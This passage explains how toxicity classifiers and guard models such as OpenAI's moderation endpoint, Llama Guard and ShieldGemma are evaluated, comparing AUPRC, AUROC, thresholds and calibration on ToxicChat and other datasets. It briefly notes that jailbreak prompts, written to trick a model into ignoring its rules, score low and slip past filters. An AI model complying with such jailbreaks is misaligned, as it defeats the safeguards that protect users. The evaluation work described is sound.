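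The two kinds of loss also appear in different categories. At the time, the endpoint had no category for drugs, weapons or crime planning, which together made up 69% of Meta's unsafe prompts. It caught 0.8% of the drug prompts. A lower threshold would not have helped much there, because when Inan and colleagues compared drug prompts with safe ones, the endpoint's AUPRC was 0.085, against a chance level of about 0.07. For violence and hate, which the endpoint did cover, its recall at a threshold of 0.5 was still only 38.8%. A lower threshold would have been more useful for this category, because the AUPRC was 0.666, against a chance level of about 0.19.

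Llama Guard had no such gap on this test set. Its AUPRC was 0.945, and at the same threshold of 0.5 its precision was 88.0% and its recall 86.4%. But Meta had trained it on prompts from the same collection. On ToxicChat, which Llama Guard had not been trained on, Xie and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.635 and a recall of 39.6%.

### Why harmful messages score below the threshold

One cause is that a classifier gives high scores to messages that resemble the harmful examples it learned from, so a new kind of harmful message tends to score lower. If benign messages score lower still, the classifier still mostly ranks harmful messages above benign ones, even though the harmful ones score below 0.5. Hu and colleagues also ran the endpoint on a second set of chatbot prompts, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 71.5% of the harmful prompts scored above 0.5, compared with 14.9% on ToxicChat. They attribute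 the difference to ToxicChat's many ambiguous prompts. About a quarter of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat's test set are also jailbreaks, which are written to trick a model into ignoring its rules and may not look abusive.

The harder text made the endpoint's ranking worse, but it affected the scores more. At a 1% false positive rate, the endpoint's recall was 82% on the LMSYS prompts and 39% on ToxicChat. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught almost nine tenths as many harmful prompts as it did at that false positive rate on the LMSYS prompts, but less than four tenths as many on ToxicChat.

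A second cause is a difference between the share of harmful messages in training and in use. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is harmful are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of harmful messages, multiplied by how many times more likely the text is among harmful messages than among benign ones. A classifier trained as a probability model learns the prior odds of its training data. If harmful messages are more common where it runs, all its odds are too low by the same factor. Dividing the odds by 12, as in the ten-message example, is the right adjustment when prevalence falls from 30% to about 3.4%, the share of texts with an undesired label in OpenAI's early random sample. So a classifier with good probabilities for that traffic would score messages far too low on a dataset like the ten messages. This would not affect its AUPRC, because multiplying all odds by a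 constant preserves their order.

The training mix can also push scores too high. About 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's training data were unsafe, compared with 7% harmful prompts in ToxicChat, so the mix alone should make its odds about 12 times too high on ToxicChat and lead it to flag far too many prompts. But the figures from Xie and colleagues imply that it flagged only about 4%, so the unfamiliar text seems to have mattered more than the training mix. The same may be true of OpenAI's endpoint, because active learning raised the share of harmful texts in its training samples to around 40%. Some individual categories remained rare, though, so their scores could still be too low.

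Combining category scores adds another complication. The endpoint scores hate, harassment, violence and so on separately, and Inan and colleagues define the overall score as the maximum:

overall score = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ).

If each category score is a correct probability, the probability that a message violates at least one category is at least the maximum score and at most the sum of the scores. Suppose a message scores 0.4 for hate, 0.4 for harassment and 0.3 for violence. The maximum is 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5. But if the three categories were independent, the probability that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 75%. The maximum is nearly right when categories overlap heavily, as hate and hateful threats do, and too low when they don't.

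Unlike the other changes described so far, taking the maximum can alter the ranking. A message with a single score of 0.45 would rank above the one just described, even though that one is more likely to break some rule. The maximum can also be too high if the scores contain errors, because one mistaken high score is enough to raise it for a benign message. None of the tests on ToxicChat measured how much taking the maximum lowers recall.

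Guard models can have a related problem when one prompt contains several safety policies. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.74 for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, and attributes the poor result to the low probabilities the model produced with such prompts.

Finally, the provider may have wanted a strict threshold. Hu and colleagues suspect that model providers have very little tolerance for false positives, which would make sense when harmful messages are rare. If the endpoint's recall and false positive rate on ToxicChat carried over to traffic with a prevalence of 3.4%, about one in three of its flags would be wrong. At a 10% false positive rate, more than three in four would be wrong.

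OpenAI has not said publicly whether it reasoned this way. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses the endpoint to score the harmfulness of generated text, notes that the endpoint does not expose the threshold that turns scores into flags. The ToxicChat results suggest that the threshold wasn't much stricter than 0.5, because the flag's recall was 14.5% and 14.9% of harmful prompts scored above 0.5. If so, the classifier missed harmful prompts more because it gave them low scores than because its threshold was unusual.

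### Guard models in 2026

The results so far concern models from 2023 and 2024. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer guard models on six datasets and reported both AUPRC and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. They chose 0.5 because operators often don't know the prevalence needed to tune the threshold properly.

The table lists six of the models with their ToxicChat results. The fourth column gives a lower bound on the best F1, calculated from AUPRC with the inequality above. The last column comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

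| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 is at least | Harmless PHTest prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 97.5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 98.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 89.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 87.9% |

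Several of these models still have a lower F1 than their ranking of messages allows. Qwen3Guard 4B, from Alibaba, has the highest AUPRC on ToxicChat of all 13 models, but its F1 is at least 0.07 below the best its ranking allows. The two ShieldGemma models with the lowest F1 fall short by at least 0.30 and 0.20. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has no proven shortfall, so the problem may not affect the whole family.

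F1 alone doesn't show whether a model flags too few messages or too many, but results on PHTest's harmless prompts can suggest which. ShieldGemma 27B passes 98% of these prompts, so it probably flags too few messages on ToxicChat. IBM's Granite Guardian 2B wrongly flags 72% of them and Qwen3Guard 4B flags 24%, so their thresholds are probably too low. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its "strict" mode because it performed best that way.

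On another of their datasets, F1 is enough to show that a classifier missed most of the unsafe responses. They reduced SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses, to prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, so about half of the examples should be unsafe. ShieldGemma 27B had an AUPRC of 0.82 there but an F1 of only 0.28. If at least half of the responses it flagged were unsafe, which guessing would achieve, its recall was at most 20%.

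Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek and colleagues propose LLaDA-Guard, which instead hides parts of the text and computes the log-likelihood of filling them in correctly, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its score is the first log-likelihood minus the second, and it flags the text if the score is positive. LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1 of the 13 models, 0.849, although Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher average AUPRC (0.941 against 0.927). They conclude that LLaDA-Guard's advantage comes from more usable scores and not merely from better ranking.

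They also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which can hide the problem when harm is rare. On ToxicChat, ShieldGemma 27B had an F1 of just 0.30, but its calibration error was 0.042, close to LLaDA-Guard's 0.040. A classifier that gave every ToxicChat prompt a score of 0.07 would have an error close to zero and never flag anything. On SafeRLHF, where low scores are wrong half the time, ShieldGemma 27B's error was 0.294.

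Scores that are misplaced relative to the threshold often lead to too many flags instead of too few. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions in ordinary language but return a probability or a choice instead of text. Harmful posts made up about 30% to 42% of each of the three datasets they used for harmful-content detection, so they weren't rare. On HateXplain, a set of social-media posts, Jev had an average precision of 0.651. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall was 94.4%, but it flagged 81% of all posts, and only 49% of its flags were correct.

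Laya's scores also depended on the form of the question. When it was asked for the probability that a HateXplain post was offensive, it caught 70.1% of the offensive posts at a threshold of 0.5, with a precision of 48.5%. When it was asked to choose between two labels for the same posts, it caught 6.1%, with a precision of 72.3%.

Mazzoni and Failla saw the same kind of effect when they gave the models five similar posts along with earlier moderation decisions about them. On posts from the social network Bluesky, this improved Laya's ranking slightly, with average precision rising from 0.427 to 0.454. But the probabilities rose so much that recall at a threshold of 0.5 went from 55% to 96% and accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Judged by average precision alone, the change was an improvement, but a site that kept its threshold at 0.5 would have flagged more than three quarters of all posts.

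Moving the threshold doesn't always solve the problem, because some models give almost every message a score near 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When the false positive rate was capped at 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave its verdict directly had smoother scores, which left room to adjust the threshold.

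### The endpoint's current model

OpenAI replaced the model behind the endpoint in September 2024, after the ToxicChat tests described above. In its announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI describes the new scores as calibrated probabilities that content violates its policies. It says one benefit is that thresholds should keep working when it releases later models.

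Calibrated scores can still produce low recall at a threshold of 0.5. If 200 of 1,000 messages score 0.4 and the other 800 score 0.025, the scores are perfectly calibrated when 80 of the first group and 20 of the second are harmful. A threshold of 0.5 catches none of the 100 harmful messages, while a threshold of 0.4 catches 80 of them with a precision of 40%. Calibration makes it easier to choose a threshold, but the choice still depends on how much worse a missed message is than a false alarm. Calibration also may not hold on text or rules that differ from OpenAI's.

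Two studies found low recall with the current model. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested moderation tools on Weibo and Reddit posts from communities around otome games (romance games aimed mainly at women). The endpoint's flag had a recall of 12% on one of the two sets and 6% on the other. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), the endpoint caught 8.6% of therapists' toxic or inappropriate responses.

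Both comparisons used only the flags, so neither has an AUPRC to compare with the recall. But other figures suggest that the threshold was not the main problem. In the otome study, the flag's precision was only 41% and 17%, far below the older model's 81.5% on ToxicChat. In the therapy study, the endpoint's balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and the share of benign responses it passed) was 52.6%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.4%. The endpoint was therefore only about 2.5 times as likely to flag a toxic response as a benign one, compared with nearly 60 times for the older model's flag on ToxicChat.

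The otome study also compared the endpoint with Perspective API, but not on equal terms, because it used the thresholds that gave Perspective its highest F1 on the same posts. These were 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit, well below the usual 0.5. On the set where the endpoint had 17% precision and 6% recall, Perspective had 25% precision and 39% recall. Since Perspective was better on both measures, lowering the endpoint's threshold might not be enough to match it. Part of the difference could also come from the labels, because the researchers' idea of toxicity in these communities may differ from the policies OpenAI trained its model to enforce.

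## What does AUPRC reward, and when does it rank classifiers differently from other metrics?

AUPRC and AUROC both measure the quality of a classifier's whole ranking, but AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top, so the two metrics can rank the same two classifiers differently. Researchers have argued for twenty years about which one to trust when positives are rare. A moderation system may use such a small part of the ranking that neither metric describes the system's performance well.

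### The case for AUPRC

Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. When benign messages are plentiful, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but can sharply lower precision. At a 1% false positive rate on ToxicChat, for example, OpenAI's moderation endpoint catches 141 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 47 benign ones. Another 100 false positives would raise the false positive rate only to 3.1% but lower precision from 75% to 49%.

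Saito and Rehmsmeier made the same case with simulated classifiers. Two of them have an AUROC of 0.8 but differ in "early retrieval", meaning how many positives they place at the very top of the ranking. In the first, positive scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and negative scores are mostly low. In the second, negative scores are spread evenly and positive scores are mostly high. At a false positive rate of F, the exact recall is F^(1/4) for the first classifier and 1 − (1 − F)⁴ for the second. These formulas give the figures in this table.

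| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 31.6% | 3.9% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| AUPRC with equal classes | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC with ten negatives per positive | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The two classifiers have the same AUROC, although the first catches eight times as many positives at a 1% false positive rate. The first has a higher AUPRC at both prevalences, and by a wider margin when positives are rarer.

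AUROC and AUPRC also ranked classifiers differently on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier retested five programs that look for microRNA genes (microRNAs are short regulatory molecules). On a dataset with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but about twice the AUPRC (0.106).

### The areas can disagree only if the curves cross

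One curve dominates another if it is at least as high everywhere. Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given dataset, one classifier's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its precision-recall curve does. This is because two classifiers with thresholds set to give the same recall catch the same number of harmful messages. The one with the lower false positive rate has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision, and vice versa.

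If one classifier's curve dominates the other's, AUROC and AUPRC both rank that classifier first. The two metrics can disagree only when the curves cross, as the two simulated curves do at a false positive rate of about 28%.

When curves cross, the disagreement can be extreme. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Two invented rankings give almost the same figures:

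| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Order, from the top | 10 harmful, 748 benign, 10 harmful, 1,252 benign | 250 benign, 20 harmful, 1,750 benign |
| AUROC | 0.813 | 0.875 |
| Average precision | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Harmful messages in the top 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Messages to review to find all 20 | 768 | 270 |

A moderator who has time to review only 20 messages should use ranking A, because the top 20 in ranking B are all benign. But a moderator who has to find every harmful message should use ranking B, which requires reviewing only about a third as many messages. AUPRC mostly measures how useful a ranking is for the first task, and AUROC comes closer to measuring how useful it is for the second.

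AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to AUPRC when harm is rare. Another ranking of the same 20 harmful and 2,000 benign messages could place 17 harmful messages first and the other three very low, giving it ranking B's AUROC of 0.875 and an average precision of 0.85. *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* (Mihelich, 2024) derives general limits on each area given the other, and a method for telling when a higher AUROC guarantees a higher AUPRC. It concludes that AUPRC is sometimes more informative and should then be prioritized, especially on imbalanced data.

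### How AUPRC weights false positives

McDermott and colleagues set out to refute the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC whenever positives are rare. Their first theorem sets the formula for AUROC mentioned earlier, one minus the average false positive rate, beside a matching one for AUPRC:

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × E[F(t) / S(t)].

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen harmful message, E is the average over those scores, and p is the prevalence. With the threshold at t, F(t) is the false positive rate and S(t) is the share of all messages that the classifier flags. So (1 − p)·F(t) / S(t) is the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision.

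In the ten-message example from the first section, the average share of wrong flags is (0 + 1/3 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.28, so the average precision is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

The formulas differ only in the division by S(t) and in the prevalence, which is the same for every classifier on a given dataset. Dividing by S(t) makes a false positive matter more when the classifier has flagged few messages. One false positive among three flagged messages lowers precision by about 33 percentage points, but one among 300 lowers it by about 0.33 points. A false positive has the same effect on AUROC in both cases.

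The second theorem applies this to correcting a single mistake, which McDermott and colleagues define as a benign message ranked directly above a harmful one. The ten-message ranking has two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and the other at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping the two messages in either pair corrects that mistake.

| | Ranks of the harmful messages | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
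| Original ranking | 1, 3, 6 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| High mistake corrected | 1, 2, 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Low mistake corrected | 1, 3, 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

AUROC rises by the same amount either way, but the high correction adds 0.11 to average precision and the low one only 0.03.

Correcting the higher of two ranking mistakes usually raises AUPRC more than correcting the lower one. McDermott and colleagues' theorem states that this is always true, but there are exceptions for average precision. Correcting a mistake by moving the kth harmful message from rank r + 1 to rank r raises average precision by k / (r(r + 1)), divided by the number of harmful messages. Suppose a ranking starts with ten benign messages, followed by a harmful one, a benign one and a harmful one. Correcting the higher mistake adds 0.0045 to average precision, while correcting the lower one adds 0.0064. Exceptions like this can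 occur only where precision is higher at the lower mistake, which is unusual in a classifier that ranks well.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how the classifier will be used, or when missed positives are especially harmful.

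The last piece of advice is weaker than the others. If missed threats are the main concern, the threshold will be low, so the mistakes that matter are low in the ranking. AUROC gives these mistakes more weight than AUPRC does, but no more than it gives mistakes at the top.

### Groups and categories with different prevalence

A third theorem concerns fairness. Suppose a dataset mixes two groups of people, and the classifier's scores are calibrated for the group where positives are rarer. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most becomes almost certain to be between two members of the other group. Calibrated scores for a group with almost no positives must be close to zero, so mistakes within that group are far down the combined ranking, where correcting them adds little to AUPRC.

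McDermott and colleagues tested this on two simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they repeatedly made the single correction that most improved the chosen metric. In a second, more realistic experiment, they shuffled all the scores slightly in 15 random ways, kept the best result, and repeated this for 25 rounds. Selecting by AUPRC improved the group with more positives much more than the other group, whose AUROC fell in the shuffling experiment. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together.

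Results on real data were milder. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four common fairness datasets, with sex and race as the group attributes, and tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to do better on the group with more positives. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, AUPRC favored the group with more positives more strongly than AUROC did. This effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905), but the correlation is based on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration, which they describe as one of its largest limitations.

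None of these experiments involved toxicity classifiers, but categories of harmful messages also differ in how common they are. In OpenAI's early traffic, sexual content was nearly 90 times as common as hateful threats. A team that picks a classifier by a single AUPRC for all harmful messages may therefore pick the one that is best at finding sexual content. Switching to AUROC would not fully solve this, because AUROC averages over harmful messages, most of which would still be sexual content. Separate results for each category or group are a better check.

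### How researchers have responded

To study how the case for AUPRC spread, McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, but never that the area under it is better for comparing models.

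Two other groups defended AUROC in the same year. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers at three prevalences from 1% to 50%. As expected, each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same, so they reject the idea that imbalance inflates it. They also argue that the ROC curve doesn't hide poor performance, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it.

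For early retrieval, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate, which they set at 10%. Over that range, Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated classifiers have average recalls of 45% and 18% at any prevalence, so the partial area separates them, which the full area could not. But 10% is too lenient for most moderation. If 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier with perfect recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of only 9%.

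Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 metrics and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They object to both AUPRC and partial AUROC because each mixes a measure of ranking with an unstated view about which errors matter. They recommend reporting AUROC for the ranking, a calibration plot for the scores, and a separate measure such as net benefit, which states explicitly how much a false alarm counts against a correct flag. They also object that AUPRC doesn't directly consider true negatives, which they say usually matter in medicine but may be largely irrelevant in some other fields.

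AUPRC still has supporters. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, compared metrics on fraud, protein and air-pollution datasets in which 0.17% to 2.9% of examples were positive. They conclude that AUROC can hide practically important differences between classifiers when one kind of error is more serious than the other. Blopig's *Optimising for PR AUC vs ROC AUC*, an Oxford research group's reply to McDermott and colleagues, accepts their mathematics but still recommends reporting AUPRC. It argues that a high AUROC can convince people unfamiliar with a field that an unsolved problem is solved. It also advises looking at the shapes of the curves, since some applications need high precision only up to a moderate recall.

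These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that AUROC ignores prevalence and that AUPRC depends on it. They disagree mostly about whether a metric for comparing classifiers should reflect how often positives occur in one particular dataset. It probably should if a moderation team's test set resembles its traffic. This is harder to justify if the test set has a much higher share of harmful messages than the traffic does.

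Beam also compared how well each metric separates classifiers of similar quality despite random variation in the test set. In simulations with 10,000 cases, AUPRC's uncertainty was typically about 10% larger, and about 30% larger for poor classifiers at low prevalence. AUPRC did better only for excellent classifiers, with an AUROC of 0.95, at prevalences of 20% or less. The best toxicity detectors can be in this range. The recall figures that Hu and colleagues published for their detector on ToxicChat imply an AUROC of at least 0.96.

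### How an area can hide the region that matters

A busy service may be able to tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1% from an automatic filter. Hu and colleagues suspect that recall at such a low rate is the most relevant metric in practice, so they reported it alongside AUPRC for three detectors, including the OpenAI endpoint with its 2024 model and the original Llama Guard.

The third was their own detector, MULI, which uses the scores that Llama 2 assigns to every possible first word of its reply to a prompt, including words such as "Sorry" that often begin a refusal. A logistic regression model trained on labeled prompts combines the most useful of these into one toxicity score.

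In this table, MULI was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts for the first test and on ToxicChat for the second.

| Test set | Detector | AUPRC | Recall at 10% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MULI | 0.982 | 98.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI endpoint | 0.976 | 98.2% | 81.6% | 63.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama Guard | 0.927 | 93.4% | 67.5% | 7.3% |
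| OpenAI moderation dataset | OpenAI endpoint | 0.870 | 82.4% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | MULI | 0.858 | 78.5% | 37.2% | 24.9% |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Llama Guard | 0.847 | 75.9% | 34.9% | 14.6% |

On LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama Guard's AUPRC is only five points below the endpoint's, but at a 0.1% false positive rate it catches 131 of the 1,798 harmful prompts, compared with 1,146 for the endpoint. About half a dozen benign prompts outscored nearly 93% of the harmful ones. (So few prompts decide the result at 0.1% that the exact figures are uncertain.)

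Llama Guard's few high-scoring mistakes barely lower its AUPRC because 26% of the prompts in the test set are harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, it wrongly flags about 52 benign prompts but catches 1,214 harmful ones, so its precision is still 96%. The same mistakes would lower precision much more in traffic where harm is rare.

If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, we can use the published recall figures to put limits on AUPRC at a prevalence of 0.1%. Llama Guard's AUPRC would be at most 0.20, and the endpoint's would be at least 0.41. The five-point gap on the test set would therefore grow to more than twenty points. Part of AUPRC's apparent weakness comes from measuring it on a dataset where harmful messages are so common.

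On the OpenAI moderation dataset, the endpoint has a slightly higher AUPRC than MULI, but MULI catches more harmful texts at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. The endpoint catches more at 10%, so the two ROC curves cross between 1% and 10%. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and for both detectors more than three fifths of those levels require a false positive rate above 1%. A service that can't accept a rate that high would probably prefer MULI despite its lower AUPRC. MULI's lead at 0.1% is weak evidence on its own, because that limit allows only about one false positive in this dataset, but MULI also leads at 1%.

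Moving a detector to unfamiliar data can also reduce AUPRC much less than it reduces recall at a low false positive rate. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, MULI's AUPRC was 0.982 when it was trained on prompts from the same source and 0.959 when it was trained on ToxicChat. Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 66.9% to 31.3%.

Two detectors can have the same AUPRC but very different recall at a low false positive rate. Before building MULI, Hu and colleagues tried two simpler methods on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. One had Llama 2 reply to each prompt 100 times and used the share of refusals as the score. The other used only Llama 2's score for "Cannot" as the first word of its reply. Both had an AUPRC of 0.793, but at a 1% false positive rate the first caught no harmful prompts and the second caught 13%. The first method probably failed because of tied scores. If Llama 2 refused some benign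 prompts all 100 times, those prompts would share the highest possible score with the most obviously harmful ones, and no threshold could separate them.

### Which metric suits which decision

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the most direct measure when a filter blocks messages automatically and its operator knows roughly how many false positives are acceptable. When nearly all traffic is benign, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 wrongly flagged messages per million, whether harmful messages make up 0.1% or 0.01% of traffic. The metric also allows comparisons with a model that gives only yes-or-no answers. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 71.8% of harmful ToxicChat prompts with a false positive rate of 1.4%, while MULI caught 86.7% at the same rate.

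A partial AUROC is more useful when the acceptable false positive rate is known only as a range, such as anything up to 1%. It averages recall over that range, so it depends less on the exact scores of one or two benign messages. Researchers should justify the limit and choose it before they see the results, since a different limit can change which classifier ranks first.

AUPRC suits a ranked review queue like the one in the first section, if nobody knows in advance how far down it moderators will get. It is also a reasonable way to choose between classifiers when false alarms are the main concern, as long as the test set has about the same prevalence as the traffic. If it doesn't, recalculating the curve for the expected prevalence is better than comparing the published AUPRC values.

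AUROC is the better choice for comparing a classifier's ranking ability across datasets or over time, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. It is also a sensible default for early research with no specific application, especially if the classifiers are still mediocre. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a filter, because a classifier can have an AUROC of 0.875 and still rank 250 benign messages above the first harmful one, as ranking B does.

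## How is AUPRC calculated when a model answers only safe or unsafe?

AUPRC requires a score for every message, but many moderation tools are language models that answer with a single word. Researchers can usually get a score from the probability the model assigns to that word. When they can't, the precision-recall curve has only one measured point, and the area under it depends heavily on how the software joins that point to the ends of the curve. For example, GPT-4's yes-or-no answers on ToxicChat give an AUPRC of either 0.41 or 0.66, depending on the method.

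### Taking a score from the first word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Llama Guard begins every answer with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, so Inan and colleagues used the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as the score. Xie and colleagues also used the probability of "unsafe", while Hu and colleagues subtracted the logit of "safe" from the logit of "unsafe".

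Suppose a prompt gets a logit of 2 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", and every other token has negligible probability. The "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit is −1, so the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. The model answers "safe", but the prompt still ranks above one with a difference of −5, for which the probability of "unsafe" is 0.7%.

A prompt's score can be the probability of "unsafe" or the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". If "safe" and "unsafe" have all the probability between them, both scores give the same ranking and so the same AUPRC. The rankings can differ when other tokens have some of the probability. For example, prompt A might have 50% on "unsafe", 10% on "safe" and 40% on other tokens, while prompt B has 60% on "unsafe" and 40% on "safe". Prompt B ranks higher by the probability of "unsafe". Prompt A ranks higher by the difference in logits, because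 "unsafe" is five times as likely as "safe" for A and only 1.5 times as likely for B.

Other researchers handle the leftover probability differently. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives the same ranking as the difference in logits. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, take the probability p of whichever word the model outputs. The score is p if that word is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". The choice of method should matter little for a guard trained to give only these two answers. Chegini and colleagues found that the two probabilities usually added up to almost 1 before rescaling.

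### Services that return only labels or levels

Some commercial services do not reveal probabilities. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level from 0 to 6 for each of four categories, so taking the highest of the four levels gives only seven possible scores. Inan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues left Azure out of their AUPRC comparisons and reported measures at a single threshold instead. Inan and colleagues tried all six thresholds and chose the best one for each dataset. This probably favors Azure, because they tuned the threshold on the test data.

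*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) compared 19 guardrails using F1, recall and the false positive rate. It left out AUPRC because Azure and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails don't expose scores, and because there was no clear evidence that token probabilities are calibrated. The first reason is convincing, but AUPRC doesn't require calibrated probabilities, since it uses only the order of the scores.

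Asking the same question many times can turn yes-or-no answers into a score. Hu and colleagues' detector, described in the previous section, does this using the share of refusals. They also tried it with fewer replies per prompt.

| Replies per prompt | Possible scores | AUPRC | Recall at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.714 | 0% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.771 | 0% |
| 100 | 101 | 0.793 | 50% |

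AUPRC rose slowly as the number of replies per prompt increased. Even with ten replies per prompt, every threshold that caught any harmful prompts also flagged too many benign ones, so more than 10% of the benign prompts must have had the highest possible score. Generating 100 replies to every message would take far too much computation for a live filter.

### Three ways of joining the points

Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "safe" or "unsafe" for each ToxicChat prompt and measured a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 83.1%. On a test set with 362 harmful and 4,721 benign prompts, this means GPT-4 caught about 301 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 333 benign ones. Xie and colleagues did not publish an AUPRC for GPT-4, but we can calculate one using each of three common rules.

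All three use GPT-4's point and the point where the classifier flags everything, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.071.

**Steps.** Average precision multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at the end of it:

0.831 × 0.475 + 0.169 × 0.071 = 0.41.

**Straight lines.** The trapezoidal rule joins neighboring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids underneath. It also needs a starting point, which scikit-learn's curve places at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1:

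0.831 × (1 + 0.475) / 2 + 0.169 × (0.475 + 0.071) / 2 = 0.66.

**Curved interpolation.** Davis and Goadrich pointed out in 2006 that precision doesn't change in a straight line as recall rises. They assume instead that false positives accumulate at a constant rate between two points. If the first point has TP true positives and FP false positives, then after x more true positives

precision = (TP + x) / (TP + x + FP + s·x),

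where s is the number of extra false positives per extra true positive. Between GPT-4's point and flagging everything, s is (4,721 − 333) / (362 − 301), or about 72. The area under the whole curve is 0.42.

The curved rule gives the precision that would result if an operator flagged a random selection of the prompts to which the model gave the same answer. For example, to raise recall from 83% to 90%, the operator could flag a random 41% of the prompts that GPT-4 called safe. This would catch about 25 more harmful prompts but flag about 1,800 more benign ones, so precision would fall to 13%. The straight line gives a precision of 31% at the same recall.

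The error is larger between the starting point and GPT-4's point. Halfway along, the straight line has a recall of 42% and a precision of 74%. But GPT-4's answers don't show which prompts it is most sure about, and flagging a random half of its "unsafe" prompts gives the same recall with a precision of only about 47.5%. This part of the curve accounts for 0.22 of the 0.25 difference in AUPRC between straight lines and steps.

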